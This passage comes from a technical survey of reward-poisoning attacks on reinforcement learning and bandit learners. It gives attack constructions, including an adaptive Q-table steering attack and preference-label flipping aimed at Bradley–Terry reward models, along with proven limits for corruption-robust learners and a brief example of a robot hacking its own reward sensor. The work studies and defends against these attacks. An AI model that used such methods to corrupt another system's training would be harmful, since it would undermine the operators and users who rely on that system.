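The paper's example is a corridor of five states in which each move costs 0.1 and reaching the right-hand end earns 1. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall whenever it is at the left-hand end. From there, heading right is worth about 0.39 and bumping into the wall first is worth about 0.25, so g is about 0.14. The attack must fail below 0.0069 and can succeed above 0.132. In simulations, attacks also worked at 0.1, so the upper threshold is not the real boundary. (The simulated agent used a fixed learning rate, which the theorems do not allow.)

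Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best actions are worth much more than the alternatives. This helps only if the limit on the size of the attacker's changes stays the same. Multiplying every reward by ten widens the gaps tenfold, but it adds no protection if the attacker can also make changes ten times as large.

The attack behind the upper threshold gives each action in each state a fixed false reward. The agent has to discover these rewards by random exploration, and the time it needs to try every action in every state can grow exponentially with the number of states. A second attack uses the agent's Q-table at every step to steer the agent.

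1. It ranks the states where the attacker wants a particular action, starting with the one farthest from where episodes begin.
2. On the way to that state, it changes each reward just enough to make the action that leads there the highest entry in the table.
3. Once the agent arrives, the attack makes the target action the highest entry in the same way.
4. It then steers the agent to the next state on the list, without disturbing the actions it has already set.

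The bound on the time this attack takes grows exponentially with the number of states the attacker cares about. It grows only polynomially with the total number of states, as long as the attacker cares about at most on the order of the logarithm of that total. The attack also needs larger changes, because a single update may have to overturn the agent's ranking of its actions. In the corridor, the required cap was 1 in simulation.

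Over 100,000 rounds in the corridor, the agent lacked the target policy for an average of 9,430 rounds under the fixed attack with a cap of 0.2, and 30.4 rounds under the adaptive attack with a cap of 1. That comparison is unfair because the caps differ, but Zhang and colleagues also tested both kinds of attack with a cap of 2 on corridors of 3 to 12 states. As the number of states increased, the time without the target policy grew exponentially under the best fixed attack they found and linearly under the adaptive attacks. With a cap of 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones.

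These figures are numbers of rounds, and a fast attack can still require a large budget C. The fixed attack also raises the rewards of the target actions, so the attacker keeps altering rewards after the agent has adopted the target policy. With a cap of 0.2, the attack adds about 0.14 to the reward each time the agent bumps into the wall, and the total grows in proportion to T.

### Bounded rewards and control over actions

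Rangi and colleagues require every altered reward to stay between 0 and 1. They also let the attacker change a reward only when the agent departs from the target policy, which keeps the attacker from altering rewards in almost every round. They construct an environment and a target policy for which no reward attack that follows these rules can force the agent to adopt the policy.

A target policy can be impossible to force because actions also affect later rewards. Suppose the target action at a junction earns 0.5 and leads to a road where the target policy earns 0.1, while the other action leads to a road where it earns 0.8. The attacker can cut the other action's immediate reward to 0, but no lower, and can't change the 0.8. The target action then earns 0.6 in total and the other action earns 0.8, so the agent chooses the other action. In a bandit, actions don't affect later rewards, so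 the cut to 0 would be enough.

Control over actions alone isn't always enough either, as Rangi and colleagues show with another constructed example. Controlling both actions and rewards always works. Whenever the agent chooses an unwanted action, the attacker substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0. At the junction, the agent records that it took the other turn, received 0 and ended up on the road worth 0.1, so it values that turn at 0.1 and the target at 0.6. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the environment. Against a learner whose regret grows at the best possible rate, the number of replaced actions and the total change in reward are both of order √T. A known robust algorithm rules out any attack that succeeds against all such learners with a lower order of manipulation.

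Without the limit on rewards, the attacker can lower the reward for the unwanted turn as far as necessary. Rangi and colleagues prove that the attacker can then force any target policy by changing rewards alone, again with an attack cost of order √T and without knowledge of the environment.

### Features that tie actions together

Most attacks discussed so far target agents that keep a separate estimate for each action in each state. Large systems can't do that, so they describe actions by features and generalise from one to another. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021) examines bandits in which an arm's expected reward is a linear function of its features. Because the arms are correlated, lowering one arm's apparent reward also changes what the learner expects from others. The paper proves that solving a convex quadratic program shows whether an attacker can force a given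 target arm with only a small total change to the rewards. For some sets of arms, no such attack exists, even against a learner with no defence.

A news site has three articles. Article A is all sport, with features (1, 0), B is all politics, with features (0, 1), and C is half of each, with features (½, ½). The learner gives each topic a weight, multiplies each of an article's features by the matching weight, and adds the results. With weights of 0.9 for sport and 0.3 for politics, A earns 0.9, B earns 0.3 and C earns 0.6. The attacker wants the site to show C.

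C's reward is the average of A's and B's under any pair of weights, so it can't exceed both. If C had to beat each of them by at least ε, adding the two conditions would give 0 ≥ 2ε, so the largest possible margin is zero. The attacker reaches it by making A and B both appear to earn 0.6, the same as C.

Rewards that fit no pair of weights don't help the attacker either, at least against an optimistic learner such as UCB. C's estimate is the average of A's and B's, whatever data the learner has seen. Its exploration bonus is always smaller than the average of theirs, because the bonus works like the length of a vector, and the average of two vectors pointing in different directions is shorter than the average of their lengths. C's total score is therefore always below the higher of A's and B's, so the learner never shows C.

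One-hot features, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), remove this obstacle because they give each article its own weight. The attacker can then leave C's reward at 0.6 and make A and B appear to earn 0, so that C leads by 0.6. The articles and their true rewards are the same as before, and only the learner's description of them has changed. The two features protect the learner from this attack, but they would also prevent it from ever learning that readers unexpectedly loved articles that mix sport and politics, if that were true.

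Intrinsic robustness also applies to one target at a time. With the original features, the attacker can easily make the site show B, the worst article. If the attacker reports 0 for A and 0.15 for C, those values fit weights of 0 and 0.3, which put B ahead by 0.15.

### An exact test for linear decision processes

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend this kind of test to agents that take many steps. In a linear Markov decision process, or linear MDP, each action in each state has a vector of d features, φ(s, a). At step h of an episode, the expected reward is the inner product of φ(s, a) with a vector of weights, θ_h, and the probability of each next state is also linear in the features. It follows that Q-values are linear in them too. To test a target policy, the program looks for false weights θ′_h that make the margin ε as large as possible, subject to three constraints:

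- Q′(s, target action) ≥ Q′(s, a) + ε, for every other action a
- φ(s, target action) · θ′_h = φ(s, target action) · θ_h
- the length of θ′_h is at most √d.

Here Q′ is the Q-value under the false weights. The inequality requires the target action to have the highest Q′ at every step, in every state that the target policy reaches with positive probability. The equality leaves the target action's reward unchanged in those states, so the attacker only has to change rewards there when the agent takes a different action. The limit on length keeps the false rewards within the range that the model allows for genuine ones.

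By the theorem, the target is attackable if and only if the largest margin, ε*, is positive. "Attackable" means that the attacker can make any no-regret learner follow the target in all but a vanishing share of T episodes, with a total reward change that grows more slowly than T.

If ε* is positive, the attacker changes the reward only when the agent departs from the target policy, using the false weights to calculate the replacement. As with the oracle attack, the target then looks best, so the agent can depart from it at most regret/ε* times, and each departure requires only a bounded change. If a learner's regret reaches 10,000 after a million episodes, it departs at most 100,000 times when ε* is 0.1. When ε* is 0.001, the limit is ten million departures, which is more than the number of episodes. A target with a tiny positive ε* is therefore attackable in theory, but the bound may be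 too loose to be useful over a realistic run.

For the other direction, the paper needs only one no-regret learner that resists. It uses LSVI-UCB, an optimistic algorithm for linear MDPs. Suppose an attack whose total corruption grows more slowly than T did make this learner follow the target policy almost all the time. The number of true or nearly true rewards it collects along the target's path would then grow in proportion to T, so its estimates there would approach the correct values. The proof shows this step by step, backwards from the end of the episode. The attacker could still influence the estimates in directions that the target's path never explores. But the learner picks the target action only if that action's optimistic score is at least as high as the others', so its estimates would yield weights that satisfy the program with a margin of zero or more. If ε* is negative, no such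 weights exist, so the attack is impossible.

The appendix proves this only for negative ε*. When ε* is exactly zero, as in the example with three articles, the main text gives a short argument that covers only attacks of the type the program describes. The proof also uses a version of LSVI-UCB with much stronger regularisation, which pulls the estimates towards zero, and shows that this version is still a no-regret algorithm. A robust verdict therefore does not guarantee that every ordinary learner will resist attack.

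When episodes last one step, the program recovers the condition for linear bandits. With one-hot features and a cap of Δ on each change, it recovers Zhang and colleagues' upper threshold as a sufficient condition for an attack. For the environment that Rangi and colleagues constructed, ε* is −0.1. The junction example above would have a different result, because Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues let the attacker alter any reward in states that the target policy never visits. The attacker could lower the reward on the road worth 0.8, and would have to do so only when the agent went there.

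Requiring the target action to be best in every visited state is a strict condition. An attacker who only wants the agent to do badly, or who would accept a similar policy, may succeed even when the program finds no feasible attack. The paper gives a version that searches a set of acceptable policies, provided that they all visit the same states. Otherwise, the attacker has to test them one by one.

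An attacker who doesn't know the environment must first estimate it. For that case the paper bounds the cost by a term of order

d^(3/2) · H^(5/2) · S · T^(3/4),

where H is the length of an episode and S the number of states. The bound relies on several further conditions, including a particular kind of optimistic learner and enough exploration. With 20 states, 10 features and 10 steps, the size of the paper's synthetic test problems, the factors before T^(3/4) multiply to 200,000. Changing every reward by the maximum would cost 10T, so, leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is informative only after about 10¹⁷ episodes. It establishes the rate of growth, but says little about the cost of an attack that anyone could carry out.

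### Testing the prediction on learned features

Few realistic tasks are linear in any features a designer could write down. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore used a neural network to learn features under which a task looks approximately linear, and ran the program on the result. For each of three control tasks and FrozenLake, a small grid game, they repeated the feature learning until they had 100 versions that the program classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust. They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the learned model and ran the attack for 20,000 episodes.

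They checked whether the total reward change flattened out, judged against a straight line fitted to the early part of the run, and whether the agent's behaviour matched the attacker's goal. The table gives the share of versions in which the result agreed with the program's prediction.

| Task | Attacker's goal | Vulnerable: total change flattened | Vulnerable: goal reached | Robust: total change did not flatten | Robust: goal not reached |
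|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Miss the prize | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | Run backwards | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | Climb the opposite hill | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold the pendulum at 90 degrees | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The program predicted the results of this attack well. But it classified every task as vulnerable in some versions and robust in others, and the researchers stopped the feature learning early and tuned its settings by hand to get enough of both. Each classification therefore applies to a particular set of learned features, not to a task such as Half-Cheetah as a whole. The attack also came from the same program that made the predictions. Its failure on the robust versions is weaker evidence than its success on the vulnerable ones, because a different attack might have worked. Even this attack reached its goal in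 7% to 12% of the robust versions.

The researchers also added random noise to synthetic linear problems to check whether errors in the model would change the verdict. With noise in the reward weights, at least 98% of verdicts stayed the same when ε* was above 0.1 or below −0.1. Closer to zero, the share fell from 94% at the lowest noise level to 60% at the highest. Noise in the transitions never reversed a verdict, but even a little noise in the features often did. In a realistic task, the neural network has to learn the features, so a designer would have trouble relying on a verdict of robustness as a defence.

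## Proven limits on how much reward corruption a learner can tolerate

If a designer can't count on the task being intrinsically robust, the learner must work despite some false rewards. No learner can do this if false rewards can take any form, because two different tasks may then produce the same records. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for agents whose recorded reward in each state is a fixed but unknown function of the true reward. The corruption may come from an attacker, a software bug or a broken sensor. In one of their examples, a house robot gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor.

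Suppose the robot records a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.3 in the kitchen. These records could be right, or the true rewards could be 0 in the shower and 0.7 in the kitchen, with a fault that turns every true reward x into 1 − x. The robot receives the same numbers in both cases, however long it collects them, so it behaves the same way. Over 100 steps, staying in the kitchen loses 70 compared with the best choice if the records are right, and staying in the shower loses 70 if they are wrong. Splitting the time equally loses 35 in either case, and no strategy has a better worst case. By the general theorem, if every true reward and every kind of corruption is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

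Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't prevent large losses. Everitt and colleagues construct tasks with ten states at risk, only two of them corrupt, in which an agent that maximises its recorded reward loses 0.9 per step in the long run, out of a possible 1. An agent that reasons about which records might be false can lose just as much, because it cannot find out which states are corrupt. A corrupt state produces a false reward on every visit, so the total change to the rewards keeps growing as long as the agent stays there.

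A learner can still succeed under either of two assumptions. The first is a limit, C, on the total change to the rewards, so that the adversary eventually has to stop. The second is a source of clean data. An agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that state from another state known to be safe. If at most q states are corrupt, it can also do so by observing the state from more than 2q states, because most of those observations must be correct. For example, three states are enough when one is corrupt. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can observe a state's reward from only one state, because it sees the reward only while it is in that state.

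### Random sampling in the corruption model

Lykouris and colleagues start from an elimination algorithm, which pulls the arms in rotation and permanently drops any arm whose recorded average is clearly below the highest. An adversary can make it drop the best arm by corrupting on the order of log T early rewards.

Their remedy for a known corruption budget C is to run two copies of the algorithm, one slow and one fast. In each round the learner picks the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise, and only the chosen copy learns from the reward. The adversary must choose the false rewards before this draw, so on average only 1/C of the corruption, or about one unit in total, reaches the slow copy. The slow copy can tolerate that much with slightly wider margins. Whenever it drops an arm, the fast copy must drop that arm too.

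If the total corruption C is unknown, the learner keeps about log₂ T copies of its algorithm, where T is the number of rounds, and in each round uses copy ℓ with probability about 2^−ℓ. For a million rounds, it keeps 20 copies. If C is 1,000, the learner uses copy 10 in about one round in 1,024, so that copy receives about one unit of corruption, and later copies receive less.

C multiplies the regret because the robust copies learn slowly. Ignoring logarithms, an elimination algorithm needs about 1/Δ² pulls to drop an arm whose mean is Δ below the best one's. A copy that runs once in C rounds needs about C/Δ² rounds to make those pulls. Until then, the faster copies may keep pulling the bad arm and losing Δ in reward each time, for a total loss of about C/Δ. The full bound has another factor of K, the number of arms, and is of order KC times the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior arms.

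Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced this product with a sum. Their algorithm, BARBAR, never permanently drops an arm. It works in epochs of roughly exponentially increasing length and uses only the previous epoch's rewards to estimate each arm's gap. It then pulls the arms in random order, giving an arm with an estimated gap of Δ about 1/Δ² pulls. If corruption makes a good arm look bad, the arm still gets some pulls in the next epoch, and its new average doesn't include the old false rewards. The regret is at most of order KC plus the sum of 1/Δ, again ignoring logarithms.

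With 10 arms, a million rounds, C = 1,000 and a gap of 0.1 for every inferior arm, the older bound is 900,000 and BARBAR's is 10,090, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner that pulled an inferior arm in every round would lose only 100,000.

Pulling arms in a random order matters most for arms that the learner rarely pulls. Suppose the learner pulls an arm in 100 randomly chosen rounds out of 10,000, and the adversary, without seeing which rounds those are, subtracts 1 from the arm's reward in 100 rounds. On average, only one of the false rewards falls on a round in which the learner pulls the arm, so the arm's average recorded reward drops by about 0.01. An adversary who saw the learner's picks first could corrupt all 100 pulls and lower the average by 1.

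A loss of order C is unavoidable even in the corruption model. In an example from Lykouris and colleagues, two arms have means that differ by 1, and the adversary makes them look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess in those rounds, so it loses C/2 of true reward on average.

This lower bound and BARBAR's upper bound differ by a factor of K. Gupta and colleagues found an example in which BARBAR's regret is of order KC, and left open whether a different algorithm could avoid the factor of K without extra assumptions. Wang and colleagues give the achievable extra regret from corruption as C alone, citing the BARBAR paper and a later one, but the theorem in the BARBAR paper has KC.

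### When the attacker sees the pick first

In the attack model, random sampling no longer dilutes the corruption, because the attacker can save the budget for rounds when the learner pulls an arm the attacker wants to suppress. Wang and colleagues therefore use an elimination algorithm that makes no random choices and has margins wide enough to cover the whole budget. If the learner knows C, the algorithm works as follows.

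1. Treat all K arms as candidates, and pull each candidate once per pass.
2. After n passes, calculate each candidate's recorded average and the margin √(log(2KT/δ)/n) + C/n.
3. Drop every candidate whose average is more than two margins below the highest average.
4. Repeat with the remaining candidates until round T.

The first term of the margin covers random noise, where δ is the accepted probability of failure. The second covers the attack, since changes that add up to C can't move the average of n rewards by more than C/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's true mean stays within the margin of its recorded average, so the algorithm doesn't eliminate the best arm, however the attacker divides the budget.

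In the earlier news site example, visitors read on average 0.8 of story A and 0.5 of story B. With T = 1,000,000, δ = 5% and C = 100, the learner drops story B after about 1,910 pulls of B if the recorded averages match the true means, compared with 810 if it allowed for no attack. Each pull of B adds 0.3 to regret, so the protection adds about 330 even when nobody attacks. If the attacker uses the whole budget to make A look worse, the learner drops B only after about 2,390 pulls.

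For an arm with gap Δ, the term C/n becomes small compared with the gap after on the order of C/Δ pulls. Each of those pulls loses Δ, so the extra loss per arm is of order C, regardless of the gap. Over K arms, this adds a term of order KC to the usual regret of log T times the sum of 1/Δ. Lykouris and colleagues had already used the same margins in the corruption model. Their theorem had a C/Δ term for each arm, though they remarked that the factor 1/Δ could be removed.

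An attacker with budget C can always inflict a loss of order KC on a learner with K arms. In the proof by Wang and colleagues, one arm gives a reward of ε, the others give 0, and the attacker replaces every ε with 0. The attacker uses budget only when the learner pulls the good arm, so the budget lasts for C/ε of those pulls. To find the good arm, the learner may have to pull half the arms that many times and lose ε on nearly every pull, for a total loss of about KC/2. An adversary in the corruption model would have to hide the good arm's reward in every round, whether or not the learner pulled it, so the same budget would run out after C/ε rounds and the learner would lose only about C.

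The wide margins work only if the learner's assumed budget is at least as large as the real one. If it is too small, regret may grow in proportion to T. For an unknown budget, Wang and colleagues divide the run into phases, each twice as long as the last. The learner starts with an assumed budget of √T/K and halves it in later phases. Once the assumed budget falls below the true budget C, the learner may drop the best arm, but the margins are still wide enough to keep some arm that is nearly as good. The extra regret is of order KC², compared with KC for a known budget.

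### Why low regret makes a learner easier to ruin

The square comes from a limit on every algorithm of this kind. An attacker with a budget of order R can make regret grow in proportion to T for any learner whose regret without an attack is at most R. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* proves that a budget of 2R is enough when there are two arms.

To see why, suppose that arm A has an average reward of 0.5 and arm B has an average reward of 0.25. Each pull of B adds 0.25 to regret, so a learner with regret R pulls B at most 4R times. Now suppose that B's true average is 0.75, and the attacker subtracts 0.5 whenever the learner pulls it. The learner sees the same rewards as before, so it again pulls B at most 4R times. The attacker subtracts at most 4R × 0.5 = 2R in total, while the learner pulls A, which is now the worse arm, in all the other rounds and loses 0.25 each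 time.

A learner with regret of order log T is therefore vulnerable to an attack with a budget of order log T, which agrees with Liu and Shroff's attack. If the regret is of order √T, a budget of order √T is enough. The same relation holds for a learner that is given C. Its wide margins give it regret of order KC even without an attack, so the budget needed to ruin it is larger than the C it is designed to tolerate.

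Standard UCB can tolerate some corruption when recorded rewards must stay between 0 and 1. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, prove that once t is large enough, UCB has pulled every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t, whatever rewards it has received. With ten arms and a million rounds, that is at least 13 pulls of each arm. An attacker whose total changes to the rewards grow more slowly than log T can't cancel the effect of enough of these pulls to make UCB's regret grow in proportion to T. The result depends on the limited range, because Zuo's attack on unbounded rewards needs total changes of only order √(log T).

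The table compares the bounds for 10 arms, a million rounds and a corruption budget of C = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this budget is enough to erase 1,000 clicks, or one per thousand rounds. The lower bound in the last row applies to learners whose regret without an attack is of order √T.

| Setting | Extra regret that an algorithm provably stays within | Value | Extra regret that no algorithm can avoid | Value |
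|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption model, C unknown | KC | 10,000 | C | 1,000 |
| Attack model, C known | KC | 10,000 | KC | 10,000 |
| Attack model, C unknown | KC² | 10,000,000 | C² | 1,000,000 |

In the last row, the upper bound is ten times the most any learner could lose in a million rounds, so it guarantees nothing useful. Wang and colleagues prove two more bounds for an unknown budget, KC√T and √(KC) · T^(2/3), by running many copies of a learner with different assumed budgets and selecting among them. In that row these bounds are ten million and one million, so they guarantee nothing useful either.

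A vacuous bound doesn't prove that an attack with this budget would succeed. The operator could choose a limit of 1,000 in advance and run the algorithm for a known budget. The extra regret would then be at most about 10,000 for any attack within the limit, but there would be no guarantee against a larger one. A learner with higher regret in normal use might also do better against an unknown budget. The proofs don't rule out an algorithm with regret of order T^(3/4) + C^(4/3), or about 42,000 here, but Wang and colleagues do not provide one.

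### Arms that share features

In linear bandits, the extra regret an attack causes depends on the number of features, d, instead of the number of arms. For a fixed set of arms and a known corruption budget C, *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* gives an elimination algorithm whose extra regret over T rounds is of order d^(3/2) · C · log T. If the budget is unknown, the regret rises by a further C². The paper also proves that no algorithm can avoid extra regret of order dC.

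He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, matched that lower bound up to logarithmic factors in a more general setting, where the available arms may change every round, as when a news site publishes new articles. An elimination algorithm can't work there because it needs to pull the same arms repeatedly.

Their learner estimates the value of each feature by regression. In ordinary regression, a false reward for an unusual article does a lot of damage because there is little other data about its features. He and colleagues reduce the damage by giving each reward a weight of

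min(1, α / uncertainty),

where α is a constant and the uncertainty describes how little the learner knows about the arm when it pulls it. The uncertainty shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n counts similar earlier pulls by their weights. With α = 0.05, a reward has a weight of 0.1 when n is 4 and its full weight once n reaches 400. False rewards for unfamiliar articles then have less influence, but the learner also gets less from the honest ones.

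When the corruption budget C is known, the regret is of order d√T + dC, and both terms match lower bounds. When C is unknown, He and colleagues run the algorithm as if C were √T, which gives regret of order d√T for any attack up to that size. They also prove that beyond √T, no algorithm with near-optimal regret without corruption can guarantee regret better than proportional to T. This result covers the example with a million rounds, because ten separate arms are equivalent to ten one-hot features. The budget of 1,000 in that example is exactly √T, and the bound is about 10,000.

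Variety among users can make an unknown corruption budget C easier to tolerate. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* considers a greedy algorithm that always picks the arm that looks best for the current user. If users differ enough, the algorithm collects varied data without deliberate exploration, because different arms look best for different users. Its extra regret is proportional to C, even though it isn't given C, but this regret grows as users become more alike.

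All of these bounds assume that the true rewards follow a fixed rule. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) drops this assumption. An adversary chooses new true values for the features in every round, and an attacker can change the recorded reward after the learner picks an arm. Learners for problems with changing rewards usually pick at random and divide each reward by the probability of picking that arm, which makes their estimates correct on average. If an arm is picked 1% of the time, the learner multiplies its reward by 100, including any corruption in it. An adversary who must act before the pick can't exploit this, because the factor of 100 applies in only one round out of 100, but an attacker who acts afterwards can save the whole corruption budget for those rounds.

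Di and Gu replace the division by probabilities with an estimator that limits how far a false reward for any one arm can shift the estimates. For K arms and a known budget C, they prove that the regret is at most of order √(dT · log K) + dC. The best earlier bound was √(d³T) + dC. With d = 100 features and T = 1,000,000 rounds, the first term of the earlier bound is a million, the most the learner could lose. For very large sets of arms, the new bound's first term becomes d√T, or 100,000 here. However, the algorithm that achieves this has to track a number of arms that grows exponentially with d, so the result establishes what is possible but does not provide a practical method.

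In these linear problems, it still matters whether the adversary acts before or after the learner picks an action. Di and Gu's table of results lists the unavoidable extra regret as √d · C if the adversary acts before and dC if it acts after, where d is the number of features and C is the corruption budget. With 100 features and a budget of 1,000, these come to 10,000 and 100,000. The two figures aren't directly comparable because C measures corruption differently in the two models.

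### Agents that take many steps

Corruption is harder to tolerate when an agent also has to learn where its actions lead. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) studies an adversary who chooses both the rewards and the transitions in some episodes. The agent doesn't know C, the number of corrupted episodes.

The elimination methods that protect bandits don't carry over directly, because they choose at random among the remaining actions. Suppose an agent reaches a reward only by making 20 correct two-way choices in a row. Random choices would get there about once in a million episodes. An optimistic agent explores much more efficiently, but false rewards can easily mislead it. The 2019 paper combines the two approaches by running several layers of learners with different tolerances for corruption, where the more robust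 layers correct the faster ones.

For S states, A actions and T steps in total, the regret is at most of order

(C + 1) · [ √(SAT) + AS(C + S) ],

times logarithms and a power of the episode length. In this bound C multiplies the regret, as it did in the first bandit results. With 20 states, 5 actions and a million steps, and leaving out the factors for episode length, ten corrupted episodes give a bound of 143,000. A hundred give 2.2 million, which is more than the agent could lose.

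The paper also describes a simpler method that allows for a fixed amount of corruption from the start. For any C below √(T/SA), which is 100 in this example, its regret is of order √(SAT), or 10,000 before multiplying by the same factors. The more complicated algorithm does better on easy tasks, where the best actions are clearly better than the rest, and its regret there can be as low as order log T when few episodes are corrupt.

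*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning (2021)* handles an unknown amount of corruption C by running several copies of a learner, each set for a different value of C. Each copy runs in a random share of the rounds, so dividing its total reward by that share estimates what it would have earned over the whole run. If one copy's estimate falls short of another's by more than noise and its own regret bound can explain, its value of C must have been too low.

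He and colleagues list the bounds that this approach achieves for linear bandits. One of its algorithms has the same bound whether or not the learner knows the corruption budget C. The adversary in that work acts before the learner picks an arm, as in the corruption model. This is consistent with the results for separate arms, where not knowing C adds little to the regret in the corruption model but can change the C term in the regret to C² in the attack model.

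If an attacker controls a constant share ε of the data, the total corruption C grows with the number of rounds T, as εT, so a fixed budget describes this attacker poorly. A bound of order KC, where K is the number of arms, then allows a loss of about Kε per round, however long the learner runs. With ten arms and a share of 1%, that is about 0.1 per round.

The same arithmetic applies offline, where an agent learns from a stored log and can't try an action again to check its reward. Suppose a log holds 100,000 records, divided equally among ten actions, and an attacker can falsify 1% of them. If the attacker uses all 1,000 false records on one action, they make up a tenth of that action's data and can shift its average reward by as much as 0.1. A log ten times as large with the same share of false records allows the same shift. If an action had only 1,000 of the 100,000 records, the attacker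 could falsify every one, and no method could recover its true reward from the log.

### How many verified rewards restore normal learning

Clean data can protect a learner even if the attacker has an unlimited budget. In the model of Rangi and colleagues, the learner can pay to see the true reward of a pull, for example through an audit or a secure connection. A secure connection prevents anyone from changing a rating on its way to the learner, but only an audit could catch a rating written by a fake account.

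In the simplest defence, the learner verifies every reward while it explores, until it has identified the best arm with high confidence. It then pulls that arm for the rest of the run and ignores all further feedback, so the attacker can no longer affect its choices. The expected number of verified rewards is of order log T times the sum of 1/Δ², and the regret is of the same order as without an attack.

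For ten arms with gaps of 0.1 and a million rounds, this comes to about 12,400 verified rewards, or 1.2% of the rounds, ignoring constant factors. With gaps of 0.3, about 1,400 are enough. Rangi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can keep its regret at order log T with fewer than order log T verified rewards, so the dependence on T is the best possible.

The theorem assumes that the arms do not change. If they do, ignoring feedback prevents the algorithm from adjusting, so a restaurant that gets a worse chef would stay at the top of the list. There is also a small probability that the first stage lasts until the end of the run. A second algorithm, based on UCB, has no separate exploration stage and still needs only order log T verified rewards on average.

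Small gaps are the main difficulty. With gaps of 0.01, the formula gives 1.2 million verified rewards, more than the number of rounds. If the operator can verify only N rewards, the learner can't reliably distinguish arms whose means differ by less than about √(K/N), and an attacker with an unlimited budget can make the unverified rewards useless. In the worst case the learner then loses about √(K/N) in every round. Rangi and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret of order T · √(K/N), which is about 32,000 for ten arms, a million rounds and 10,000 verified rewards. If each verification counts as one unit of regret, the total of regret and verifications is at least of order T^(2/3), or 10,000 in this example.

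When the attacker's budget is limited as well, a modified version of BARBAR uses verified rewards to correct averages that have moved too far from them. In the corruption model, C in BARBAR's bound becomes the smaller of C and T/√(N/K), ignoring logarithms. With 10,000 verified rewards in the same example, T/√(N/K) is about 32,000, so verification improves the guarantee when the attacker's budget is 100,000 but not when it is 1,000.

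Rangi and colleagues outline a similar result for the attack model when the learner knows C. They leave open whether a limited number of verified rewards can improve the bound when the learner does not know C. They also raise the possibility of a weaker check that would show whether someone had altered a reward, but not the reward's true value.

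## Proven limits when the feedback is a comparison between two options

The most efficient attacks on numerical rewards use a few extreme false values, such as the recorded reward of −3.25 that kept UCB away from the better arm for ten million rounds. A comparison has only two possible results, so an attacker can only flip a preference label. The damage from a flip depends on how the learner turns labels into scores.

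Most of the theory uses the Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula behind reward models. In this model, people prefer option A to option B with probability 1/(1 + e^−x) when A's score is x points higher. If A won a share p of the comparisons, the learner inverts the formula to estimate A's lead as log(p/(1 − p)). The table shows the effect of flipping some of A's wins in 100 comparisons.

| A's wins – B's wins | Estimated lead of A | Lead after one flip | Flips needed to put B ahead |
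|---|---|---|---|
| 52–48 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 3 |
| 88–12 | 1.99 | 1.90 | 39 |
| 99–1 | 4.60 | 3.89 | 50 |

Flipping one vote changes an answer's estimated lead most when people almost all agree, because the curve is nearly flat there, so a small change in the share of wins corresponds to a large change in score. An attacker who wants to distort the scores would therefore target these one-sided comparisons. The ranking is easiest to reverse when people are almost evenly split, so an attacker who wants to change which answer looks better would target close comparisons instead.

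### Dueling bandits

In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two arms in each round and sees only which one won. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, measure regret against the Condorcet winner, an arm that beats every other arm more than half the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, such an arm exists unless two arms tie for the top score. With real preferences there may be no such arm, since a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

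The regret in a round is the average margin by which the best arm would beat the two arms the learner picked. If the best arm would beat one with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.6, the margins above 0.5 are 0.2 and 0.1, so the regret is 0.15. The learner avoids regret only when it compares the best arm with itself, and it gets no information from that comparison.

Saha and Gaillard run two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm, one for each side of the duel, and treat a win as a reward. They prove that the expected regret of the duel is the average of the two copies' regrets. Each copy's chance of winning changes as the other learns, so the algorithm must handle changing rewards. With a suitable algorithm, robustness to corruption carries over from ordinary bandits to duels.

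*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) lists the resulting bound as C + Σ(1/Δ) + √K, where C is the number of flipped labels, K is the number of arms, and the sum runs over the margins Δ by which the best arm beats each of the others. With ten arms, margins of 0.1 and 1,000 flips, this is about 1,100, ignoring constants and logarithms. For an earlier algorithm, from *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (2021), the paper lists a bound that comes to about 1.1 million in the same example. Both bounds are for the corruption model, in which the adversary must act before the learner picks.

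### Flipping labels after seeing the pair

Di and colleagues instead study the attack model, in which the adversary sees the two options and the true winner before deciding whether to flip the label. Each option has d features, its score is a linear function of them, and the available options may change every round.

The learner fits the Bradley–Terry model to all past comparisons and weights each one by min(1, α/uncertainty), the rule He and colleagues used for numerical rewards. Here, the uncertainty measures how little the learner knows about the difference between the two options.

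The weights limit the effect of each flip. Weight times uncertainty never exceeds α, so C flips can add at most αC to the learner's estimation error. Di and colleagues set α to √d/(C√κ), where κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns score leads into probabilities. The flips then add at most √(d/κ), which is about as much error as honest randomness causes anyway. Low weights also slow down learning from honest comparisons, and this adds a term proportional to C to the regret. Ignoring logarithms, the bound is of order

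(d√T + dC)/κ.

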